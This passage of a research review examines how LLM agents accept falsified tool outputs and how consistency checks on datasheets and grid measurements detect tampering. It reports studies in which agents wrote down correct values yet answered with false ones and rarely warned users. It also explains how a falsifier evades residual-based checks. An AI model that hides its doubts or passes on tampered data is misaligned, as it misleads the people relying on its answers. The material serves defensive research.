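Agents accepted false results much more often when the arithmetic was harder. When the error was plausible and kept the correct sign, they adopted 20.5% of false results in additions and 64.4% in multiplications. They seem to have compared the tool's output with their own rough estimate, which works best when the arithmetic is easy. Agents can't estimate a looked-up property such as yield strength this way, because nothing in the question determines it.

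The source of a false number made an even larger difference. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers and 3.8% when they appeared in the prompt under a "Context" heading. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the tool version told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. There was no such gap for false search results, which agents adopted 75.4% of the time from the tool, 77.4% from the user and 82.7% from the context. Operators therefore cannot assume that a model that rejects a wrong sum in a prompt will also reject it from a calculator.

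### Stronger models and longer tasks

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger ones on 90 of the questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the smaller models' averages, but they are still not low. They are also imprecise, with only one run per question and a 95% interval of 13.6% to 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate.

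Other tasks were closer to an engineer's request to size a bracket, in which the agent looks up a value and then calculates with it. Each of 54 problems asked for a literary fact, linked it to a number in a table and required a calculation with that number. Six models solved more than 98% of the problems when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and code executor, and to 19.8% with web search and the code executor. The models could do this work without tools, and the override rates were around one half or higher at both steps.

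The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long documents. A sub-agent read the document and sent back a report of eight to ten sentences, in which Yang and colleagues had falsified one decisive sentence. Agents gave the false answer in 94.7% of cases, and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate is weaker evidence than it looks because, without the report, the models chose the right one of four options only 40.3% of the time, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. The result still shows how agents respond to a false report when they delegate the reading and receive only a summary.

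### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Many agents behaved as though something was wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned false results. Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before their final answer, but only in runs where the agent adopted the false value.

Two Qwen models, whose reasoning is fully visible, mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs with the code executor. That label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, so it overstates how often they questioned the value itself. Still, in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs they wrote down the correct value and then gave the false one as their answer. With web search, they mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs. GPT and Gemini models expose only summaries of their reasoning, and often none, so their lower figures are hard to compare with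 Qwen's.

Agents rarely told users about these doubts. Across web search and the code executor, 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false value included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search answers, the share was 1.5%. Someone who reads only the answer therefore can't infer from a missing warning that the agent saw no problem.

### Trying to make agents more sceptical

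Yang and colleagues tested three additional prompt instructions on six models. The first was to compare the search or tool result with the agent's own knowledge and the constraints of the task. The second was to check any conflict by using a substantially different query or calculation. The third was to disclose conflicting evidence to the user. The table gives the adoption rates.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
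|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false results most in two of the three columns, but it also made agents reject correct information. When returns were correct, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9% in web search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with the sub-agent. The instruction to verify caused almost no such loss. It could help only a little in web search, because a second query usually led back to the same false answer. An agent can check arithmetic by working it out another way, but even there the effect ranged from a 29-percentage-point drop in adoption for GPT-5.4-nano to no change for Gemma-4-31B.

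Reliability labels also had a modest effect. When each search result carried the label "Low" and the prompt included an instruction to consider it, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "High", it was 74.9%. Labels without that instruction made no statistically significant difference. The experimenters knew which results were false, but a real search provider would have to find that out before labeling them.

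Further training helped little. The most consistent method trained three models to prefer, from a pair of responses to the same false return, the one that resisted it. Adoption of false returns fell in all three models, but the largest drop was only from 83.1% to 78.4%. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of good behaviour raised adoption by about 10 to 12 points and lowered accuracy with correct returns by about 9 to 11. Each method used only a few hundred examples or questions, so the results do not rule out that training on more data would help more.

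The models' activations contained a much clearer signal. Linear probes separated correct from falsified code results with a score of at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the model had accepted the result in every example. A model's activations can therefore indicate that a number is false even when the model repeats it, at least in arithmetic that the model can do itself.

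Using this signal to change the answer proved difficult. Yang and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction associated with false returns. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy under falsification from 23% to 29%. A large shift cut adoption to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of the problems when the tool's output was correct. In the other two models, lower adoption brought no similar gain in accuracy.

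### When the true data is still within reach

Unlike Yang and colleagues, who made it hard for agents to find the truth with the search tool, Tao and Yin kept the truth available in their benchmark, ToxicBench. Agents answer questions about small tables, usually of 3 to 12 rows, and a program alters one tool result but leaves the rows intact.

Tao and Yin follow each run from the false return to the final answer:

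- The validation rate is the share of runs in which the agent obtains fresh, relevant evidence after seeing the false return.
- The recovery rate is the share that end in the right answer after such a check, or after the agent has pointed out a specific anomaly.
- The adoption rate is the share that end in the false answer. Tao and Yin call it blind compliance if the agent neither checked nor pointed out a problem, and validated poison adoption if it gave the false answer despite a check.

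With GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks, false tool results lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 67% when the agent ran in the LangGraph software framework, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These figures include runs in which the agent never called the affected tool. The false results reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs, so their effect on agents that saw them was larger. Between 27% and 53% of those agents complied blindly.

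The kind of error affected how often agents checked. In tests with GPT, Claude and Qwen models, agents looked for fresh evidence in 67% of cases where the description of the data was outdated, but in only 21% of cases where a result had the wrong label. A result that credits Store A with Store B's $450,000 has this second kind of error, and no range check can catch it because the amount is genuine.

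The same problem arose in a task that compared a treated group with a control group. The altered result read "Control −0.145", which attached a correct number to the wrong group. One agent repeated the error. Another, whose prompt included a checklist, reread the rows and answered "Treatment −0.145". The equivalent check for a datasheet is whether the value belongs to the right alloy, temper and test condition, as well as whether it looks reasonable.

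### Why a second attempt helps, and when it cannot

Tao and Yin compared several ways of having Claude Haiku 4.5 retry a task. Under falsification, the model answered 89% of the 118 tasks correctly in a single attempt. It reached 100% when it started over without seeing the first answer, 90% when it was given the first answer as an untrusted claim to verify, and 97% when it was also given a longer checklist.

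The instruction to verify added no clear benefit over a plain second attempt. The plain second attempt scored higher under automatic grading, but that grading missed some correct answers. When people graded a sample of 20 tasks, both approaches scored 100%. The extra attempts roughly doubled the time per task, from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40.

The second attempt worked because the program altered only the first suitable result. Later calls returned true data whether or not the agent was suspicious. If each call independently returns false data with probability p, two calls both do so with probability p². When p is 0.5, that is one in four, so a retry is useful. If somebody has edited the datasheet itself, p is 1, and the agent will read 300 MPa however often it opens the file.

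In an experiment with 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a false result, then either started again or reviewed its earlier work. Whether it then answered correctly depended almost entirely on whether the next result it received was true. With a true result, it was right in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When it received the same false result again, it was right in none of the 48 fresh attempts and none of the 48 reviews.

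The agents in that experiment could still have found the truth, because the individual rows and other calculations remained correct. An agent could have checked a false mean by dividing the sum by the count. None of the agents that received the false result twice successfully ran such a query. The repeated value may have looked like confirmation, although both copies came from the same tool.

Tao and Yin also ran the main tasks with repeated falsification, altering suitable results with a probability of 25% to 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but an automatic comparison could match that data to the right answer in only one run. In most of these 101 runs, therefore, the agent seems to have failed to obtain good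 evidence rather than refused to believe it.

### Errors that carry no error message

Agents handle a tool that openly fails much better than one that returns false results. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks from simulated tools and injected either an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", or a response in the correct format with wrong content. They counted a recovery when the agent tried again, found another route or stopped a task it could no longer complete. Across nine models, the recovery rate was about 37 percentage points lower for wrong content than for error messages, even with a prompt that warned of faulty tools.

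When an unannounced error affected only one call, that warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Without any faults, Gemini completed 71% of the tasks and Claude completed 77%. Model size helped less than the warning. Among six open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery.

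A careful reader could notice the unannounced errors in this test, which included negative stock counts, contradictions, missing fields and violations of physics. A false but plausible value, such as a yield strength of 300 MPa, would be harder to spot. However, the prompt forbade agents to replace a tool result with their own knowledge, which removed one defence. The results show that error messages prompt agents to recover and that wrong content often does not, but they do not show how often agents recover from subtle falsification.

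*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a similar pattern with real files, databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with injected faults, four agents ended with a confident wrong answer in 6% to 26% of cases. The agent typically accepted the faulty data immediately and based the rest of its work on it. A monitor that checked structured tool outputs and flagged what the agent should correct reduced the rate of such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

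### Making a check and using its result

Agents may not check a result even when they can. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 up to one false tool result in each of 31 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and to 81.5% for Sonnet. It returned to 100% for both models when the software required them to reconsider before submitting. When using a verifier was optional, the models called one type in 7 of 54 trials and another in 19 of 55, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

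The experiment's design probably made the compulsory second check more effective. Only one call returned a false result, so agents that repeated it got the true value, and the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. An agent reading a permanently altered datasheet would have neither advantage. The small number of voluntary checks is more relevant, because it suggests that agents may seldom use a verifier that an operator provides but does not require.

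An agent can give a wrong answer even when its search finds the right source. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents that had received a wrong hint. Ten runs with the model Qwen3.5 ended in the hinted answer. In eight of them, the search had returned the page with the correct answer, but the agent opened that page in only three. In 21 runs where another model, Nemotron, gave the hinted answer, the search never returned the right page.

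*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that detection is not enough. It studies databases that ignore part of a query but still return a plausible count. These failures are usually accidental, but the agent receives a well-formed wrong number, just as it would if someone had falsified the data. Of 15 public research databases, 11 failed silently in at least one way.

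The check relies on the fact that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. If the database ignores the word "liver", it reports 120 human liver samples. It may also report 120 when asked for human samples that are not from the liver. These two counts add up to 240, but the reported total is 120, so at least one of the three counts is wrong.

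Dip and colleagues then varied how the harness (the program that runs the agent's tool calls) responded to a failed check. The table gives the average for seven open models when the database was faulty.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Made no check | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Warned the agent and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% |

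A warning alone hardly changed the outcome, even though the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. In another version, a second model judged the counts with access to the results of the check. The agent still reported 77.4% of the counts that the second model flagged as suspect.

The warning became useful when agents were also allowed to leave the question open, which suggests that many had repeated the number because they assumed they had to give one. The share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When agents had permission but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Agents needed both a reason to doubt the particular count and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

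The same approach worked on the newest models in these studies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Withholding the count cut their wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. None of the studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and no comparable results for those families appear to be public. The 70.2% error rate gives little reason to expect a newer model to solve the problem by itself, though this test was unusually hard because the database returned only counts, so the agents could not inspect the records.

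An agent that withholds a suspect value still lacks the correct one. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks had a faulty database, their guarded agent would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would get about 25% of its answers wrong. Most of the improvement comes from questions that the guarded agent leaves unanswered.

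## Checking whether the figures agree with one another

The guard that Dip and colleagues put on research databases caught false counts without access to the true ones, by checking whether two counts and a total agreed arithmetically. Datasheets can be checked in a similar way where a definition or a physical law ties several figures together. If a falsifier changes one figure and leaves the others alone, the figures contradict each other. A few lines of code can find the contradiction without a second source, a test bench or a model that has memorized the right value.

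A data sheet can pass every check of internal consistency even if all its figures are false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in the work of AI research agents, separates checks of whether reported numbers are internally coherent from checks of whether claims agree with outside text.

### Units, totals, order and repetition

The most basic check is whether the units fit the quantity. Torque is force times length, so a torque given in newtons per metre is wrong whatever its value. A program can reduce every unit to metres, kilograms and seconds and compare the two sides of a formula. But this catches only units that measure the wrong kind of quantity. If someone changes 25 N·m to 25 lb·ft, the check still passes because both units measure torque.

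Totals are nearly as easy to check. The nominal composition of 6061 aluminium is 97.9% aluminium, 1.0% magnesium, 0.6% silicon, 0.28% copper and 0.2% chromium, which adds up to 99.98%. If someone moves the decimal point in the copper figure to make it 2.8%, the total becomes 102.5%. They can bring the total back to 100% by lowering the aluminium figure to 95.4%.

Many component datasheets list a minimum, a typical and a maximum value. The typical value can't be below the minimum or above the maximum, so a datasheet that lists a minimum yield strength of 300 MPa and a typical value of 276 MPa fails this check.

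The same figure may also appear twice, in the text and in a table, or in two systems of units. Many sheets for 6061-T6 give the yield strength as both 276 MPa and 40 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch). If a falsifier changes the metric figure to 300 MPa but leaves 40 ksi, the two no longer agree, because 300 MPa is 43.5 ksi. This is the only quick check that could expose the false yield strength, and a careful falsifier can defeat it by changing the ksi figure too.

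### The alloy sheet, worked through

Physical identities are harder to satisfy by accident. Young's modulus E measures how strongly a material resists stretching, the shear modulus G how strongly it resists a sideways, sliding deformation, and Poisson's ratio ν how much it narrows as it stretches. If the material behaves the same in every direction, as ordinary aluminium roughly does, two of these fix the third:

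G = E / [2(1 + ν)]

A typical data sheet for 6061-T6 aluminum lists Young's modulus (E) as 68.9 gigapascals (GPa), Poisson's ratio (ν) as 0.33 and the shear modulus (G) as 26 GPa. The formula G = E/(2(1 + ν)) gives 68.9/2.66, or 25.9 GPa, which agrees with the listed 26.

Suppose someone raises E to 79 GPa, so that an agent underestimates how far a loaded bracket will bend. The formula then gives a shear modulus, G, of 29.7 GPa, 14% above the listed figure. To hide the mismatch by changing Poisson's ratio, the falsifier would have to set it to 0.52, but it can't exceed 0.5 in a stable material of this kind. Changing G to 29.7 GPa instead would remove the contradiction.

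Even without that second edit, rounding can hide a small change. A listed 26 can stand for anything from 25.5 to 26.5, and 0.33 for anything from 0.325 to 0.335. Any E between about 67.6 and 70.8 GPa is therefore compatible with the rest of the sheet, so the check misses a change of 2% in either direction.

Another identity is that thermal diffusivity, the rate at which a temperature change spreads through a material, equals k/(ρc), where k is thermal conductivity, ρ is density and c is specific heat. If k is 167 W/(m·K), ρ is 2,700 kg/m³ and c is 896 J/(kg·K), the diffusivity is 69.0 mm²/s. If someone raises the conductivity to 200 W/(m·K), the formula gives 82.7 mm²/s. The change creates a contradiction only if the sheet also lists the diffusivity, and many sheets don't. If the sheet lists only three of the four figures, the formula just calculates the fourth, whether the inputs are true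 or false.

No such identity links yield strength to the other figures on the sheet, because yield strength depends on the fine structure that heat treatment leaves in the metal. The T4 and T6 versions of 6061 have almost the same density and stiffness, yet T6 yields at nearly twice the stress. The only firm rule is that yield strength can't exceed tensile strength, which the sheet gives as about 310 MPa. A falsified yield strength of 320 MPa would fail this check, but 300 MPa would pass, and the bracket would still end up with a reduced safety factor.

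### From one balance to a general test

Chemical engineers have used this kind of redundancy since the 1960s in a method called data reconciliation. Suppose a plant splits a feed stream into two products, and the meters show 100 tonnes an hour going in and 61 and 45 coming out. Mass is conserved, so the extra 6 tonnes must be measurement error. If each meter has a standard deviation of 1 tonne an hour, the difference between inflow and total outflow has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. A gap of 6 is about three and a half times that, which is too large for ordinary noise.

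Reconciliation then means calculating the smallest corrections that close the balance, with less weight given to less precise meters. Here all three are equally precise, so each reading moves by 2 tonnes, to 102, 59 and 43. The calculation does not identify the faulty meter, so the engineers need another balance that includes some of the same streams, such as one based on the level in a downstream tank. An agent with the alloy sheet has the same difficulty, since a clash between E and G doesn't show which one somebody changed.

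Operators of power grids use a general version of the test. A control centre has to work out the state of the grid, which in the simplest model means the voltage angle at each junction, from meters that measure power flows. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the standard method. The readings and the state obey

z = Hx + e

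where x is the list of n unknown state variables, z the list of m readings, e the measurement errors, and H a table of numbers that follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more readings than unknowns, and the surplus, m − n, is what makes checking possible. The centre computes the best-fitting state,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more precise meters. It then calculates what the meters should have shown in that state, Hx̂, and subtracts this from what they did show. The length of the difference, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the residual. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the centre assumes that at least one reading is bad.

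The operators choose the false-alarm probability α they will tolerate, say 1%, and set the threshold τ from it. If the errors are normally distributed and each is divided by its meter's standard deviation, the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, and τ² is the value it exceeds with probability α.

The alloy sheet can be put in the same form by taking logarithms, which turn products into sums. The unknowns are ln E and ln(1 + ν). The sheet lists three values, and the identity makes ln(2G) equal to ln E − ln(1 + ν). So m is 3, n is 2, and the one surplus value provides one check. The four thermal figures, three of which are independent, add a second check. Yield strength adds one listed value and one unknown, so it adds no check. The sheet now has eight figures, six of them independent, and two checks.

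### A falsification that leaves the residual unchanged

Engineers designed the residual test to catch faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that it can miss deliberate falsification, even in versions that can deal with several related faults at once. Liu and colleagues gave the full proof in the 2011 article.

Let the falsifier add a list of errors a to the readings, and choose a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. When the control centre fits a state to the altered readings, it gets x̂ + c instead of x̂. The new residual is

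‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The two Hc terms cancel, so the false readings leave the same residual as the genuine ones. If the genuine readings passed the test, the false ones pass it too, and the estimated state is wrong by c. The falsifier can choose any c, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

On the alloy sheet, this amounts to multiplying both moduli by the same factor. Raising E from 68.9 to 79 and G from 26 to 29.8 preserves even the small original rounding discrepancy. Falsifying the yield strength is simpler because no other figure depends on it, so a change to it alone already has the form Hc.

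The altered readings are what untampered meters would show, apart from ordinary noise, if the grid were in the state x + c. Neither a different threshold nor a better statistical test on the same residual can therefore help, because the alteration doesn't change the residual. Someone with an independent measurement, or good reason to think the state x + c unlikely, can still question the readings, and Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators may spot the anomaly.

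Their proof covers the linear model, an approximation that becomes poor for large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the point to the non-linear equations that describe alternating current more fully. The falsifier then has to keep the readings on the curved surface of combinations that these equations allow, and Xiao and Weng build a method that learns to do this from data. As in the linear case, a test for violations of the physics cannot detect false values that obey the physics.

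### What the falsifier needs, on a grid and on a datasheet

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is hard to carry out. The falsifier must know H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes whenever operators take equipment out of service. The falsifier must also alter the right meters, many of them in guarded substations, or intercept their readings in transit.

However, in simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to give one state variable a chosen false value. The article also proves that an attacker who controls any more than m − n meters, whichever they are, can always construct a falsification that passes. Another version of the attack also uses the margin below τ, much as a falsifier could use the rounding on the alloy sheet to shift E by 2%.

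Both obstacles mostly disappear for a datasheet. The equivalent of H is in any engineering textbook, and it doesn't change from day to day. Anyone who can edit one cell of a PDF can usually edit the others. With two checks among eight figures, an attacker who controls any three can always find false values that pass, and an attacker can falsify yield strength without changing any other figure. Consistency checks on a document therefore work best against falsifiers who are careless, in a hurry, or able to alter only part of what the agent reads.

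That last case is more common than it may seem. In Tao and Yin's benchmark, for example, the untouched table rows contradicted the false total. An attacker who controls one supplier's page does not control a calculator, a standard in the company's own library or the figures on another supplier's page.

The defence follows from the same algebra. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, by Bobba and colleagues, shows that protecting a set of "basic" measurements, n readings that together determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient to detect these falsifications. If the falsifier can't change those readings, Hc must be zero at each of those meters, which is possible only if c is zero. If the protected readings leave any part of the state undetermined, the falsifier can change that part and go undetected. Independently verifying some state variables can replace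 protecting some of the meters.

In the grid with 300 junctions, this comes to roughly 300 protected meters out of 1,122. For the alloy, the saving is much smaller. An agent that has the true E from a source the falsifier can't reach will notice if someone raises both moduli, but the falsifier can still lower ν to 0.25 and raise G to 27.6. If the agent also has the true ν, it can detect a false G. Redundancy can extend protection from a few figures to others that depend on them. The yield strength, which a bracket designer needs, is independent of the other figures, so the only way to protect it is to obtain it from a safe source.

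### How often screeners find faults

Published physical data have been systematically screened for two decades. *Improvement of Quality in Publication of Experimental Thermophysical Property Data* (Chirico, Frenkel and colleagues, 2013) describes an arrangement between the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and five journals that together publish about 80% of new data on properties such as density, viscosity and vapour pressure. After a paper passes peer review but before the journal accepts it, students at NIST enter its numbers into a program. Software then checks ranges, plots trends and compares the values with an archive that held 4.9 million measurements in 2013.

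Nearly 1,000 articles a year went through this procedure, and about one-third had significant problems that peer review had missed. A later conference abstract from the same group, *Current State of Thermophysical Property Measurements and Reporting in Scientific Publications*, reports fixable problems in up to 50% of manuscripts and says that faults were generally more common in journals outside the arrangement. It concludes that "no published property value can be blindly used without expert evaluation."

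These rates include problems other than internal contradictions. The most common problem was a missing or far too small uncertainty, and the next most common group included disagreements with earlier literature. But some of the uncertainty problems are visible within the paper itself. In one paper, the stated uncertainty in pressure was 0.01 kilopascals, but the data points scattered by about 2 kilopascals, 200 times as much.

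The screening also shows what a strong physical identity can do. In a mixture of two liquids, the two components can't depart from ideal behaviour independently. At constant temperature and pressure, the Gibbs–Duhem equation requires

x₁ d(ln γ₁) + x₂ d(ln γ₂) = 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the two components and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how far each departs from ideal behaviour. A full set of measurements of pressure, liquid composition and vapour composition contains more than the equation needs, so the surplus can serve as a test. NIST combines four tests of this type with a check against the pure components and computes a quality score.

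One submitted paper on pyrrolidine and water scored 0.05 because its authors had swapped the column headings for liquid and vapour. After they corrected the headings, the score rose to nearly 0.50. Chirico and colleagues say that nothing else in the procedure would have caught the error. A range check would have missed it because every number in the table was a genuine measurement. In subjects where this kind of test exists, it can also catch a falsifier who moves true figures to the wrong row or condition.

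Honest copying errors now tend to be large because authors copy whole columns between spreadsheets. Entire columns are commonly wrong, while single transposed digits have become rare. In one viscosity table, a duplicated column made every value at one temperature inconsistent with the rest, which was obvious in a plot. A falsifier would be more likely to change one number and leave the trend intact.

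NIST also learned to check papers before publication. At first it checked them after acceptance, and corrections could appear as much as three years after the original paper, by which time people were already using the wrong data. NIST then began sending reports to editors before peer review, but the journals often relied on authors to confirm that they had made the corrections, which proved unreliable. Authors fixed the errors once they had to do so to get published.

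### Means that cannot exist

Psychologists have a check that needs even less information. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 is 69.4. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers produces 3.47.

Brown and Heathers call this GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM Test*, they looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. A related program, statcheck, recalculates p-values (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) from the other statistics in the same sentence. According to *Beyond fabrication*, statcheck checked about 250,000 p-values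 and found contradictions in about half the papers.

GRIM works well only for small samples. With 20 whole-number answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean picked at random fails four times out of five. With 100 answers or more, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect a false mean. It can also give a wrong result if the sample size is ambiguous, if the authors rounded in an unusual way, or if the data were never whole numbers. A falsifier who knows about the test can easily pass it by choosing a possible mean, such as 3.50 for 20 answers.

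If half of all honestly reported papers contain a contradiction, finding one is weak evidence that someone falsified the source. It is still a good reason not to use the conflicting figures in a calculation. The same applies to datasheets, so an agent has better evidence for reporting that two figures disagree than for reporting an attack.

*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) finds that adjacent values in genuine scientific tables are related by meaningful differences and percentage changes more often than those in AI-generated tables. Checking for these relationships could help detect a wholly invented datasheet even when its figures don't contradict one another. It is less likely to catch a genuine datasheet with one altered cell, because nearly all of the original relationships remain.

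### Language models as checkers

The checks so far rely on experts who know which figures belong together. Language models could instead read an unfamiliar document, identify a table and a sentence that describe the same quantity, and write code to compare them. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from tests on scientific papers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. About a quarter of the errors were numerical. The subtle ones changed a number's second decimal place between the abstract and the body, the clear ones swapped digits or miscalculated a percentage, and the blatant ones included percentages that added up to more than 100. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check.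 Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, used the same underlying model as Claude Opus 4.7 in the table.

| Share of numerical errors found | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 79.1% | 55.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 57.8% | 4.4% | 57.8% |
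| Claude Code | 42.2% | 91.1% | 42.2% | 86.7% |

With only about 45 numerical errors per field, most of these figures are uncertain by at least 10 points either way, but the jump for Claude Code is too large to be chance. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers. With the short request, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts and did no better than the bare model. As with the optional verifiers in the previous section, a calculator made no difference until someone told the agent to use it.

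Zubeldia's team also built their own reviewer, Skepthical, which always runs code on the numerical statements. It found 80.0% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning, no more than the best of the other reviewers. Its advantage is that a person can inspect the calculation behind each finding, which is impossible when a model's output is only a claim that two numbers conflict.

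Weaker models do much worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference submissions, such as a 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract but 2.25-fold in the results. Two older open models found 12.1% of all the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt included a sentence telling them to cross-check. Without that sentence, and reading only the text, one model found 1% of the numerical contradictions and the other found 36%. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), the best of 20 models found all 12 errors in a small spreadsheet and the weakest found 4. Many of the models caught faulty formulas but missed obvious numerical anomalies.

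### False alarms

An agent could detect every error by objecting to everything, so these rates mean little without the rate of false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on the unaltered papers and had a panel of models and programs judge the complaints. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of the complaints from each system in the table were clearly false. In machine learning, the single models with detailed instructions did worse, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical's share was 2.8% in astrophysics (about three of 106 complaints) and 4.0% in machine learning (about four of 99).

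Those figures are shares of complaints of every type, not shares of correct numbers. The study does not report how many correct values a checker rejects per hundred it reads, which an engineer would want to know. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than average. Across the stronger systems, the panel judged 30% of these complaints false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

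Results can be far worse when a model reports contradictions without a calculation to support them. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for contradictions between sentences, not figures, in written rules for how AI models should behave. A model that was simply asked to list inconsistencies reported 221, of which 3 were real. In most of the other cases, the surrounding text resolved the apparent contradiction with an explicit exception or a worked example. Datasheets are also full of context that a model can miss. Yield strengths of 276 MPa and 240 MPa look contradictory to a reader who skips the column headings, which label the first as typical and the second as a minimum. Similarly, a footnote about test temperature can reconcile two very different current ratings.

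Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found the same lack of discrimination in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to review a statistical claim. One claim gave a customer retention rate of 49% from 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) from 48.97% to 49.03%. The usual formula for the width is

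2 × 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a proportion of 0.49 and a sample of 2,400, a 95% confidence interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, so the stated width of 0.06 points is almost 70 times too small. The models identified this flaw in at least 95% of their reviews. But they also criticised every valid claim they saw, so a complaint alone was not evidence of an error. The useful measure was whether the model named the specific fault. For a less familiar fault, a p-value lower than the method could produce, no model did so more than 23% of the time.

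### Checking while doing something else

An agent that sizes a bracket isn't reviewing a datasheet. It has a different job and meets the figures on the way. Pradhan and Goley tested this situation by placing the same impossible statistics in a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. The model had to settle on one number. They measured the influence of the dissenting source as

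(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a the figure from that source and c the average of the others. A score of 0 means the model followed the majority, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the score was 0.68 when the dissenter's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of method produced about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones. When the interval was impossible, between 12% and 29% of the visible reasoning traces included doubts about it, but about half to three-quarters of those still ended in an endorsement of the source.

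A warning in the prompt mostly made the models more distrustful of statistics in general, including valid ones. Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist that named the exact tests to run. A real defender could not write such a checklist without knowing the attack. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Opus fell by 0.39, but the influence of valid ones also fell, by 0.18. GPT-5.4 came closest to distinguishing the two, with drops of 0.22 and 0.04. Two open models gave the impossible statistics more weight with the checklist than without it.

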